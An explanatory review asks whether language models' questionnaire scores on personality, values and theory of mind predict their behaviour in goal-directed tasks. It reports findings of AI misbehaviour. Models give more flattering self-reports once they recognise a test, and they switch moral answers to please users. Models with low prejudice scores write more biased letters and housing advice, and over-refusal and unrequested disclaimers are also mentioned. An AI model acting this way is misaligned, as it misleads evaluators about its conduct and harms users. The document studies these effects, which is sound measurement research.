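# Do Psychological Test Scores of Language Models Carry Over to Tasks? Questionnaires and Goal-Directed Tests

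## Traits, abilities and their use in a task

Researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with instruments that psychologists designed for people. They give a model a personality questionnaire, a survey of values or a short story about what somebody believes, and treat its score as a sign that the model is agreeable, say, or can reason about other minds. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the field LLM psychometrics, after the branch of psychology that deals with measurement. These tests appeal partly because they are cheap. If a questionnaire showed how a model will behave when it advises patients or handles money, developers could skip many expensive trials of the behaviour itself. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines this hope, which depends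 on whether the answers carry over to what a model does when it has a goal to reach.

Two tests about the same event show why test scores might not carry over to tasks. In one, the model reads a story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The model is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it.

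In the other test, the model controls a character in that room and is told to get Sally to look in the box. It can talk to her, move things or wait. Nobody asks it what Sally believes. If it assumes that people look for things where they actually are, and so waits, Sally walks to the basket and the model fails. It has to tell her about the move, or take the marble out and put it back in the box while she watches. If the instruction is to get Sally to look in the basket, its best choice is to keep quiet.

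A *questionnaire-style probe*, such as the story question, is a short text question about a model's traits, values or conduct, or about people in a described situation. It usually has fixed answers. A *goal-directed test*, such as the room, is a task in which the model needs the trait or ability under study to achieve an outcome through its own actions. *Transfer* means that a score on the probe is associated with, or causes, the matching behaviour in the task.

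The word "needs" makes the second definition harder to satisfy than it looks. A model that habitually tells everybody everything would get Sally to the box without considering what she knows, and the habit would show only in the basket version.

### Tendencies and abilities

A *trait* is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as caution. A *faculty* is a psychological ability, such as working out what another person believes. Psychologists measure them differently. Ye and colleagues explain that personality tests measure typical behaviour, while cognitive tests measure speed or accuracy, so that a higher score means better performance. AI researchers make a similar distinction between a model's *propensity*, what it tends to do, and its *capability*, what it can do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but have little tendency to do so.

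Most trait questionnaires use rating-scale items, also called Likert items. Each item is a statement, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" (an example from Kocielnik and colleagues), which the respondent rates, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher reverses the scores for items with the opposite wording, then averages the items for each trait. The result is a *self-report* because it is based on the model's answers about itself.

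The traits are usually the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They are deliberately broad and are meant to describe a person at work, at home and in traffic, so the questionnaire items don't specify a setting.

The marble story, or false-belief task, is the best-known test of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to reason from them. Bloom and German (2000) trace it to Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who developed a version for children in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it in 1985 for children with autism, and their version became the standard. The test has to involve a *false* belief because, if Sally had seen the marble move, a child could answer correctly by naming its actual location, without considering what Sally believes. When her belief differs from reality, a correct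 answer requires theory of mind.

Bloom and German argue that the false-belief task is difficult even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because the child also has to follow what two characters do. A child may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. A pass is ambiguous too, and this is the more pressing worry for language models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses a well-known study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it in people.

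Hu and colleagues reject that choice with an analogy. Psychologists test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still work well for children. A test that works for one kind of subject can fail for another that reaches the answer in a different way. A language model might do so if its training text included the test items or close copies of them.

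### Reliability, validity and the correlation r

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity. A test has *reliability* if its results are consistent, so the same subject should get about the same score next week, or from another rater. *Validity* concerns what the score means. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the attribute it is supposed to measure, which the robot example puts in doubt. It has *predictive validity* to the extent that its score predicts the behaviour it is meant to predict. Children's theory-of-mind tests have some of both kinds of validity. Rakoczy (2022) reports that children who do better on them tend to help, share and comfort more, and that preschool scores predict achievement in primary school.

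The usual measure of predictive validity is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. To calculate it, a researcher converts each person's questionnaire score and behaviour score to distances from the group's average on each, in standard deviations, then multiplies each person's two distances and averages the products. If people who score high on sociability go to more parties, most products are positive and so is r. If sociability scores and party-going are unrelated, the products cancel out and r is near zero. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton personality textbook, gives the example of a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature, which have a correlation of −.34.

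A correlation r can be expressed as the accuracy of a forecast. Suppose that half of a group will show a certain behaviour, and a forecaster predicts it for the half with the higher test scores. The forecast will be right in about 50 + 50r per cent of cases, so an r of .20 gives 60% and an r of .40 gives 70%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. The square of r is the share of the variation in behaviour that goes along with the score. An r of .20 looks much weaker by this measure, at 4%.

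Unreliable measures lower the observed correlation between a questionnaire and a task. Under the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is .50, and the reliabilities are .80 for the questionnaire and .40 for the behavioural task, the observed correlation will be about .28. People's ratings of their own self-control correlate at only .10 on average with laboratory tasks of executive functioning, the mental control of attention and action. According to *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, psychologists have offered low reliability, mainly of the tasks, as one explanation. Low reliability could also explain a weak correlation in a language model.

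The correlation r measures how well the members of a group keep their order from one situation to another, so it can't be calculated for a single model on its own. Nearly everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but if the people who talk most at the party also talk most in the queue, the trait has held up and r will be high. A researcher with one model must compare it with other models, or with itself under different settings and instructions, and the two comparisons may give different results.

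### How well broad traits predict what people do

Psychologists argued for about two decades over the predictive validity of traits in people. The argument began in 1968, when Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment*. He proposed the mocking term "personality coefficient" for the correlation "between .20 and .30" that researchers repeatedly find between a personality score from a questionnaire and almost anything measured by other means (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Recent work on language models often uses a somewhat lower figure. Kocielnik and colleagues write that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours in people rarely exceed about .20.

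Mischel limited the claim to outcomes from outside the questionnaire, and acknowledged that questionnaires often correlate much more strongly with one another. The same limit should apply to models. If a model's answers describe it as cautious on two questionnaires, that is evidence about how consistently it answers questionnaires.

Questionnaires are only part of the problem. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much of the time each boy talked at meals. Newcomb was comparing behaviour with behaviour, yet the average correlation between situations was only about .14. Mischel's own later camp studies suggest why. Some children were unusually aggressive when other children came up to play and unusually mild when an adult told them off, while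 others showed the reverse. Each pattern was stable, but an average over all situations would hide it.

Defenders of traits had good replies. Estimates of the ceiling on correlations between traits and behavior later rose to .40, which is high enough to help an employer decide whom to train. The supposedly overwhelming effects of situations turned out to be similar in size. A large review of experiments in social psychology put the typical effect of a situation at .21. Traits also predict a person's average behavior over many occasions better than they predict any single act. By 2009, Funder had declared the debate over and called traits "real and important".

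Narrower questions also help. An item about how carefully someone intends to play a particular card game should predict play in that game better than an item about caution in general. But Funder points out that the closer the question comes to the behaviour, the less the answer explains. In the extreme case, the explanation is circular: someone dominates business meetings because of a tendency to dominate business meetings. This may be an acceptable trade-off for a developer who only wants a forecast for one job. But it gives up most of what made a trait score attractive to a developer who wants to know how a model will act in unforeseen situations.

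If a language model's Big Five score correlated at .20 with its behaviour in one task, it would predict that behaviour about as well as such scores do in people. A single weak result is therefore little evidence of anything peculiar to machines.

### How adults fail to use what they know

The second precedent concerns theory of mind. Healthy adults pass false-belief tests easily. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, tested whether adults use this ability when following instructions.

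A participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a four-by-four grid of compartments, some of which held everyday objects. The director told the participant which objects to move. Beforehand, the participant had hidden an object in a bag, and only the participant knew what it was. On the critical trials, the director's words matched two objects. "The tape", for instance, could mean a cassette tape that both could see or a roll of sticky tape in the bag. The director could not have meant the roll, because she did not know it was there. In the control condition, the bag held an object that did not match the director's words.

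*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that participants in the study tried to move the hidden object in 30% of the critical cases. Of all participants, 71% did so at least once in four chances and 46% at least twice. Nobody did so in the control condition. A second experiment led participants to believe that the director was wrong about the contents of the bag, which effectively made it a false-belief task, and participants still made the mistake. Keysar and colleagues concluded that adults can separate their own beliefs from other people's but do not routinely use this ability to interpret what others do.

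Hawkins and Goodman object that the director's script was uncooperative. A speaker who knows that some objects are out of sight usually adds detail to be safe, for example by saying "the cassette tape". Listeners rely on this, so they have less need to track what the speaker can see. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018), a larger replication, gives this objection considerable support. Its 116 pairs of players used a chat box and an on-screen grid, with curtains over some cells instead of the bag. Listeners picked the hidden object on 51% of critical trials when the speaker had to use the original script, and on 20% when speakers chose their own words. Listeners also learned during the task, with errors across both conditions falling from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes more generally that the director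 task is a reliable test of theory-of-mind use.

These objections change the explanation more than the finding. However odd the script was, the director could not have been talking about an object she did not know was there, and the participants had all the information they needed to work that out. The replication adds a reason for the lapse, which is that taking another person's perspective takes effort, and people make less effort when they expect their partner to do the work. It also shows how much the results of an action test can depend on the experimenter's incidental choices, since a change of wording cut the error rate by more than half, though the listeners' grasp of false belief was presumably the same.

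### Two separate questions

Both problems also arise in research on language models, where people often treat them as a single complaint that test scores do not predict behaviour. Mischel's problem is whether a reported trait shows in behaviour, while Keysar's is whether a subject uses a demonstrated ability when a goal calls for it. They need different evidence, partly because the tests differ in kind. "I am cautious" is a statement about caution, which a reckless model can produce as easily as a careful one. A correct answer about Sally is part of the performance being tested, although the model might have produced it from memory.

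To test whether a trait such as caution carries over to a task, a researcher needs a questionnaire that gives stable scores and a task in which the model can act either cautiously or recklessly. The model must also understand the task, since one that misreads the odds in a gamble will look reckless even if it tends to be cautious. The researcher then checks whether models, or settings of one model, that report more caution also act more cautiously, and compares the correlation with the .20 or .30 found in people. Changing the trait and checking whether behaviour changes too gives stronger evidence.

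Correlation is a poor tool for the question about abilities. If a model answers the story question correctly in 95 scenes out of 100, its answers hardly vary, so r is of little use. It is more informative to count how often the model acts wrongly in the scenes where it answered correctly. If it performs the matching action in only 60 of those 95 scenes, then in the other 35, or 37%, it gave the right answer about Sally but failed to get her to the right place. Some researchers call the answering *literal* theory of mind and the acting *functional* theory of mind. When the model must also find out what Sally knows and plan how to change it, the term is *planning* theory of mind.

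Those 35 failures still need a control, like the harmless object in Keysar's bag. The researcher gives the model the same room and available actions, but a goal it can reach without considering what Sally believes. If the model fails there too, it may be having trouble with the room itself. If it succeeds, the failures are related to Sally's beliefs. The model may have been unable to work out those beliefs during the task, or it may have been able to but not done so.

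## Giving a model a questionnaire and checking the score

It is easy to get a model's score for a trait such as caution, but harder to get one that would stay about the same if the questions were laid out differently. Several of the decisions that affect how stable the score is look clerical.

### From inventory to score

Most researchers borrow an inventory, or standard set of items, written for people. Two common choices for the Big Five are the IPIP-NEO, with 300 items, and the Big Five Inventory (BFI), with 44. Longer inventories tend to be more reliable because errors on single items average out. Borrowing an inventory also lets researchers compare a model's scores with those of thousands of people. But some items make little sense for a program, such as "I like to go to parties", an example from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models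 are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. The items may also be in the model's training text. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues count this among the main threats to such tests.

The alternative is to write new items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Thirty rounds with 25 models produced five reliable groups of items, but the models' self-reports still differed from their behaviour.

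The prompt needs the item, the scale and an instruction to answer with one number or letter. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) also included a short biography, such as one of a person who likes remodelling homes, and told the model to answer accordingly. They used 50 biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five of the scale, which made 1,250 versions of each test. Testing a model without a biography is closer to how users encounter it, but may produce too little variation to analyse. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) left out the biographies in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then gave the same answer to most items every time, even after the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

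Researchers can give the model each item in a fresh conversation or all the items in one. Fresh conversations stop earlier answers from influencing later ones. A single conversation is closer to how people fill in a questionnaire, but the order of the items may matter. *CAPE* (2025) compared random order, grouping by trait and rotating through the traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted a lot, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

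Running a questionnaire repeatedly shows how much the score varies by chance. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, 20 rounds of the BFI gave GPT-5 an average agreeableness of 4.27 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.18. Repeating the same prompt doesn't show whether different wording would change the score, so a careful tester also paraphrases the items and relabels the scale.

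Finally, the researcher has to turn the reply into a score. The model can write its answer, which is what a user would get, or the researcher can look up the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Suppose the answers 1 to 5 get 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. The top answer is 4, and the average weighted by probability is 3.7, which also reflects how likely the other answers were. Probabilities make results easier to reproduce, but many companies don't release them. They also produce a score for a model that would have refused to answer in writing. If the researcher uses written answers, refusals need a scoring rule. Sühr and colleagues counted each one as a 3, the middle of the scale, which makes a model that often refuses look moderate.

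### The best case for questionnaires

In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Serapio-García and colleagues set out to show that a model's scores can meet the standards psychologists apply to people's scores. They tested 18 models, from Google's PaLM to OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024.

One measure of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as scores on the items for a trait become more closely correlated. The usual minimum is .70. Flan-PaLM 62B, which had extra training in following instructions, averaged in the mid to high .90s. PaLM 62B, which is the same size but lacked that training, ranged from −.55 to .67.

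To test validity, the researchers first checked whether two personality inventories, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, agreed. Their scores for the same trait correlated at .90 on average in both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but at .05 in PaLM 62B. Scores for the same trait also had to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, by at least .40 on average. GPT-4o passed with a difference of .48, and GPT-4o mini narrowly failed with .38. The researchers then gave the models 11 more tests to see whether traits were related to other measures as they are in people. For example, agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, and in most of the larger instruction-trained models, the profiles that scored high on agreeableness also scored low on aggression.

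In the next experiment, the researchers used prompts to set a trait at one of nine levels. The prompts combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". In 11 of 12 models, the scores followed the requested level closely, with an average rank correlation of at least .80. Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score moved by 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest settings.

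So far they had compared questionnaires only with other questionnaires, and they acknowledged that the scores might agree because of the shared format. They therefore had four models, including GPT-4o, write social media posts under the same 2,250 personality prompts. Software built to judge personality from text rated the posts, and its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

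This is evidence that questionnaire scores carry over to writing, but it is narrow. The correlation is across prompts within a model, and the questionnaire and writing prompts used the same adjectives. A model told to be extremely anxious will agree that it worries and will write worried posts, so the instruction can produce the whole correlation. The comparison with people is also uneven, because they were not told to be extreme, and a wider range of personalities raises r. The experiment does not show whether a model's score predicts anything without such a prompt, and the posts had no goal that the trait could help or hinder. Serapio-García, quoted by St John's College, Cambridge, in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, presents the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour, and the method is convincing even though this demonstration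 of it is incomplete.

### Agreement, flattery and layout

Some models agree with almost anything. Sühr and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by comparing items with their opposites, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They reversed the scores of the opposite items, which is standard practice, and subtracted the average reversed score from the average score on the ordinary items. A consistent respondent should get about zero, while a program that always answers 5 on the five-point scale would get 4. The average across more than a million people was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of them, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5.

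The three models also answered another inventory, the BFI-2, as 100 different personas. People's answers to it group into five clusters, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced these clusters, although alpha was at least .70 for all three and .90 for GPT-4. Alpha is based on the assumption that a single trait drives the answers to the items, so a high value can't show that one does.

Meyer and colleagues used the comparison of opposites to split any score into two parts: the trait itself and a lean toward one end of the scale, whatever the item is about. Say a model averages 4.2 on items such as "I worry about things" and 3.4 on items such as "I keep my cool", before reverse-scoring. Half the difference is 0.4, and adding that to the scale's midpoint of 3 gives a neuroticism score of 3.4. The average of the two figures is 3.8, so the model also leans 0.8 points toward the high end.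 Depending on the trait, this lean accounted for 9–16% of the differences among nearly 21,000 people and 81–90% of the differences among 56 models.

That share concerns differences between models, so it would also be high if the models had real traits but were all alike. But most of them scored near the midpoint once the researchers removed the lean, which doesn't suggest strong shared traits. Most of the models were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, which the researchers tested in April and May 2026, leaned less. But the profiles of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus still changed substantially depending on whether the researchers used only the forward or only the reversed items.

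A questionnaire with few or no reversed items hides the problem, which even raises its alpha. The models' alpha was .85 to .96 on such questionnaires, but on balanced ones the items hardly correlated. Meyer and colleagues found this whether they scored written answers or probabilities. An alpha from a one-sided questionnaire is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence of a trait.

Balanced wording doesn't catch flattering answers, however. A model that denies worrying and says it stays calm will look consistent and calm, even if it gives those answers because they are flattering. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) exposed this bias by varying how many of 100 Big Five items a model was given at once. When GPT-4 was given 20 items instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its scores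 on the four more desirable traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person past almost nine in ten others.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to the models recognizing the test. When shown five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. When the prompt stated that a single item came from a Big Five survey, GPT-4's answers shifted about as much as with five items together. This is good evidence for their explanation because it rules out the influence of the other items. Recognition doesn't determine the size of the shift, though, since with ten items GPT-4 moved by 1.06 standard deviations and Claude 3 Opus by 0.62.

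Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Reversing all the items roughly halved the shift. The most useful check is therefore to give the same items singly and in batches, with and without a label that names the test. Researchers can also use a forced-choice test, in which the respondent picks between statements that are about equally flattering, such as being kind and being hard-working, instead of rating each one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which this format reduced faking by people. But simple scoring then shows only which traits are stronger within one respondent, so comparing models requires a more complex statistical method.

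Evidence is mixed on how much the layout of the answer options affects scores. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a model's personality profile can change when the options are labeled with letters instead of numbers or the scale is reversed, and such trivial changes can alter more than 70% of its answers. But *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the options changed the average score by only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. Both can be true, since *AuAu* averaged over models and shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A researcher assessing a single model should test it with the options in both orders and report how much its scores differ.

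### Questionnaire answers and everyday replies

A score could pass all these checks and still describe only how a model fills in questionnaires. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire scores with the replies that models favour in ordinary conversation. The figures below come from the paper's latest version. They tested eight open models, two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

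Song and colleagues gave the models long and short versions of the BFI and of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which covers ten values such as benevolence and power. They ran each scale in both directions and averaged the results. To test everyday replies, they used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots or advice forums and columns, each with five ready-made replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as benevolent if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues then calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply and averaged the log probabilities for every trait and value.

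Each model therefore had two rankings of the same traits and values. The table shows the rank correlation between them, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Comparison | Average of eight models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Values: long and short questionnaire | .74 | .42 to .94 |
| Values: everyday replies and long questionnaire | .31 | −.08 to .72 |
| Values: everyday replies and short questionnaire | .28 | −.11 to .64 |
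| Big Five: long and short questionnaire | .77 | .21 to 1.00 |
| Big Five: everyday replies and long questionnaire | .26 | −.50 to .90 |
| Big Five: everyday replies and short questionnaire | .11 | −.80 to .90 |

Questionnaire scores matched each other well but matched the replies poorly. The averages hide large differences between models. Correlations between replies and questionnaires ranged from .64 to .90 for Qwen 2.5 72B and from −.80 to .34 for Gemma 3 27B. With only five traits to rank, though, a correlation can change a lot when two traits swap places. The direction of the mismatch also varied between models, so no general correction would make the questionnaire and reply profiles match.

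Song and colleagues attribute much of the questionnaires' consistency to how obvious the items are. They showed seven of the models an item and a definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged .69 to .83 for the questionnaires and .09 for the everyday questions and replies. For example, it is obvious that "Has a forgiving nature" measures agreeableness, but not what is measured by a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

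They then rewrote the questionnaire items to make them less obvious. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have run out of things to say. In the BFI, the trait an item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewriting and 24% after. The drop for the PVQ was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could have been due to chance. With the rewritten items, answers to both questionnaires agreed more with the everyday replies. Instruction training seems to strengthen the effect of obvious wording. In four pairs of models, each with one instruction-trained model and one without that training, the trained model's PVQ answers followed the intended value more closely, but only on the original items.

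The study's weak point is its measure of everyday replies, which is the probability a model gives to a fixed text. That probability depends on the text's style and length as well as on the values in it, and replies that shared a trait or value scored no more alike than random groups of replies. A measure that noisy would correlate poorly with any questionnaire. Still, the main gap remained after correcting for length, and people's questionnaire scores did predict which of the replies they identified with. But the models weren't writing freely or working toward a goal. The study is strong evidence that consistent questionnaire answers need not come from a trait, and weaker evidence about how the models would behave.

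Song and colleagues also asked seven of the models to answer as a man or a woman, a younger or an older person, a left-wing or a right-wing person, and a person with or without a university education. They compared the resulting shifts in the ten values with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 (opposite shifts) to +1 (the same pattern), agreement averaged .60 for the long questionnaire, .47 for the short one and −.03 for the everyday replies. The questionnaire shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences. In the everyday replies, the left-wing persona scored .65 and the right-wing one −.69, as would happen if both moved the replies in the same direction.

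This seems to conflict with the social media posts, where prompted traits did carry over. The prompts may explain the difference. Serapio-García and colleagues named the trait they wanted, while a model told only that it is 80 years old has to supply the matching values itself. It may do so more readily when a questionnaire item states the value outright.

Assigning a model an occupation can also change its score. In 2024 a participant in an AI safety course gave nine models a 26-item psychopathy questionnaire, with items about manipulating people and getting away with things. Without an assigned role, the models averaged between 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5, well within the normal human range. The participant then assigned them occupations in the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. Models generally scored highest as hedge fund managers and lowest as community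 organisers, though GPT-4o mini's scores hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to rate the items when answering as an AI system, but as a male human hedge fund manager it scored around 3, the highest result in the experiment.

The experimenter suspects that the scores reflect stereotypes about occupations, and warns against reading them as a description of the model itself. The experimenter also reasons that if the scores have predictive power, a model working as a teaching agent should handle a moral dilemma better than its high-scoring counterparts. The experiment did not test this, because it ended with the questionnaire.

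## Testing whether self-reported traits predict behaviour

The usual test of whether a questionnaire predicts behaviour comes from personality psychology. Researchers give the model an inventory, then a task that psychologists have linked to one of the traits the inventory measures, and check whether the score and the behaviour are related as they are in people. For example, if agreeable people tend to give in to other people's opinions, a higher agreeableness score should predict that a model gives in more often.

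Researchers usually give the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that separating them, and measuring broad traits instead of asking about the specific behaviour, makes it harder to find a link between the model's answers and what it does.

Some researchers correlate self-report scores with behaviour scores across repeated runs of the same model, and others across different models. Another option is to subtract one score from the other. A good result on one comparison does not guarantee a good result on the others.

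### One model, many runs

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Six were small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The other six were large, and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, all since overtaken. The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

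- In the card task, the prompt describes 32 face-down cards. Good cards earn points, while a bad one costs points and ends the game. The model replies with the number of cards it would turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk-taking.
- In the bias task, the model sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" under the names of two social groups. Its score depends on how lopsidedly it gives the pleasant words to one group.
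- In the calibration task, the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. The researchers scored how far the first rating exceeded the model's accuracy and, separately, how far the two ratings differed.
- In the conformity task, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma from a user who prefers the opposite answer. The researchers counted how often it switched, as a measure of sycophancy.

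Han and colleagues ran each questionnaire and task 27 times per model, repeating every combination of three short system prompts and three temperatures three times. For each pairing of a trait with a task score, they tested whether runs with a higher self-report also showed more of the behaviour, and compared the direction of the association with the one reported for people. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction reported for people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

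The 24% of associations that passed the usual significance test is well above the roughly 5% expected if the answers had nothing to do with the tasks. Some answers and behaviours may be related, but in directions that nobody could predict from research on people. Or runs of the same model may be so alike that the test overstates the evidence. Neither explanation would help a developer, who would have to run the task anyway to learn the direction of any link.

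The largest models matched the human direction more often than the smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 64% of cases, GPT-4o in 68% and Qwen3 235B in 82%, compared with 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance. Each large model had just 28 directions to match and needed at least 20 matches to make guessing an unlikely explanation; GPT-4o had 19. Some individual results also changed with size. Higher reported agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the large models, as the researchers expected from people, but with less among the small ones.

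Some of the expected directions are debatable. For example, Han and colleagues expected self-regulation to go with more sycophancy because flattering people well takes self-control. A different reading of the human research would have changed the 52% figure, but it could hardly have produced a consistent pattern.

A bigger problem is that this design could miss a real trait. Within one model, the scores vary only because of temperature, a few words in the system prompt and chance. If GPT-4o were cautious in both its answers and its bets, it would be about equally cautious in all 27 runs, and there would be no reason to expect small variations in its questionnaire score to match those in its card-flipping. A psychologist would face the same problem after giving one person the same questionnaire 27 times and checking whether slightly higher scores came with slightly bolder gambling. Instruction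 training makes the problem worse, because the trained models' answers varied less than those of their untrained counterparts on five of the six traits. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a questionnaire can be used to distinguish a cautious model from a reckless one.

Another weakness of the card task is that its prompt tells the model to maximise its points, a problem with a correct answer. Suppose 31 cards earn 10 points each and one loses 250. After k good cards, 31 − k good ones and the bad one remain, so turning over another raises the expected score only if 10 × (31 − k) is greater than 250. This is true for the first six cards. The seventh makes no difference on average, and any after that lowers the expected score. A model that calculates this correctly will answer 6 or 7 whatever its attitude to risk, and one that gets it wrong may look reckless.

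Changing the trait on purpose gets around the lack of variation. Han and colleagues gave the models a persona, for example with the prompt "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and repeated the questionnaire and the conformity task. They then used a regression to test how well each score predicted whether a run had the persona. For reported agreeableness, the coefficient β was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the run had the persona by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

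The results varied with the wording of the persona. Across three styles of prompt, β ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for reported agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, and only one of the three sycophancy results was significant. A persona with high self-regulation likewise raised reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card task.

This is better evidence than the correlations, because the self-reports changed a lot while behaviour on the tasks barely changed. But the contrast partly reflects the choice of measures. A model can score high on the questionnaire by repeating the persona prompt. In the conformity task, the model is told to give the answer it believes is most ethical, and an agreeable character can keep its moral opinion while being polite.

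### Many models, one ranking

A developer choosing between two models wants to know whether the one with the lower sexism score will write less sexist text. Answering that requires correlating scores with behaviour across models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They paired each of several established questionnaires, covering sexism, racism and morality, with a task that users actually give chatbots.

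To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, users who were identical except for their race asked which of 20 neighbourhoods in a large American city they should live in. The researchers measured whether the models recommended richer areas to white users than to Black users. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. GPT-4o then rated how far the advice supported each of five values: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

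Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people did, but they were less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire after this change. Scores on different questionnaires still correlated much as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores correlated at .47. Support for authority correlated at .43 with benevolent sexism, which praises women as pure but treats them as needing men's protection.

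The scores were much worse at predicting behaviour. The links were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote letters for women that emphasised their warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but show more racial bias in their housing advice.

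Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. This would explain why a low score doesn't guarantee good conduct, but it doesn't by itself explain a reversal. The reversal might occur because larger models know more. A larger model has probably learned both which opinions to reject and which neighbourhoods are mostly white or Black, and knowing the neighbourhoods makes it easier to steer people by race. The study can't test this explanation, and it used only one task for each questionnaire.

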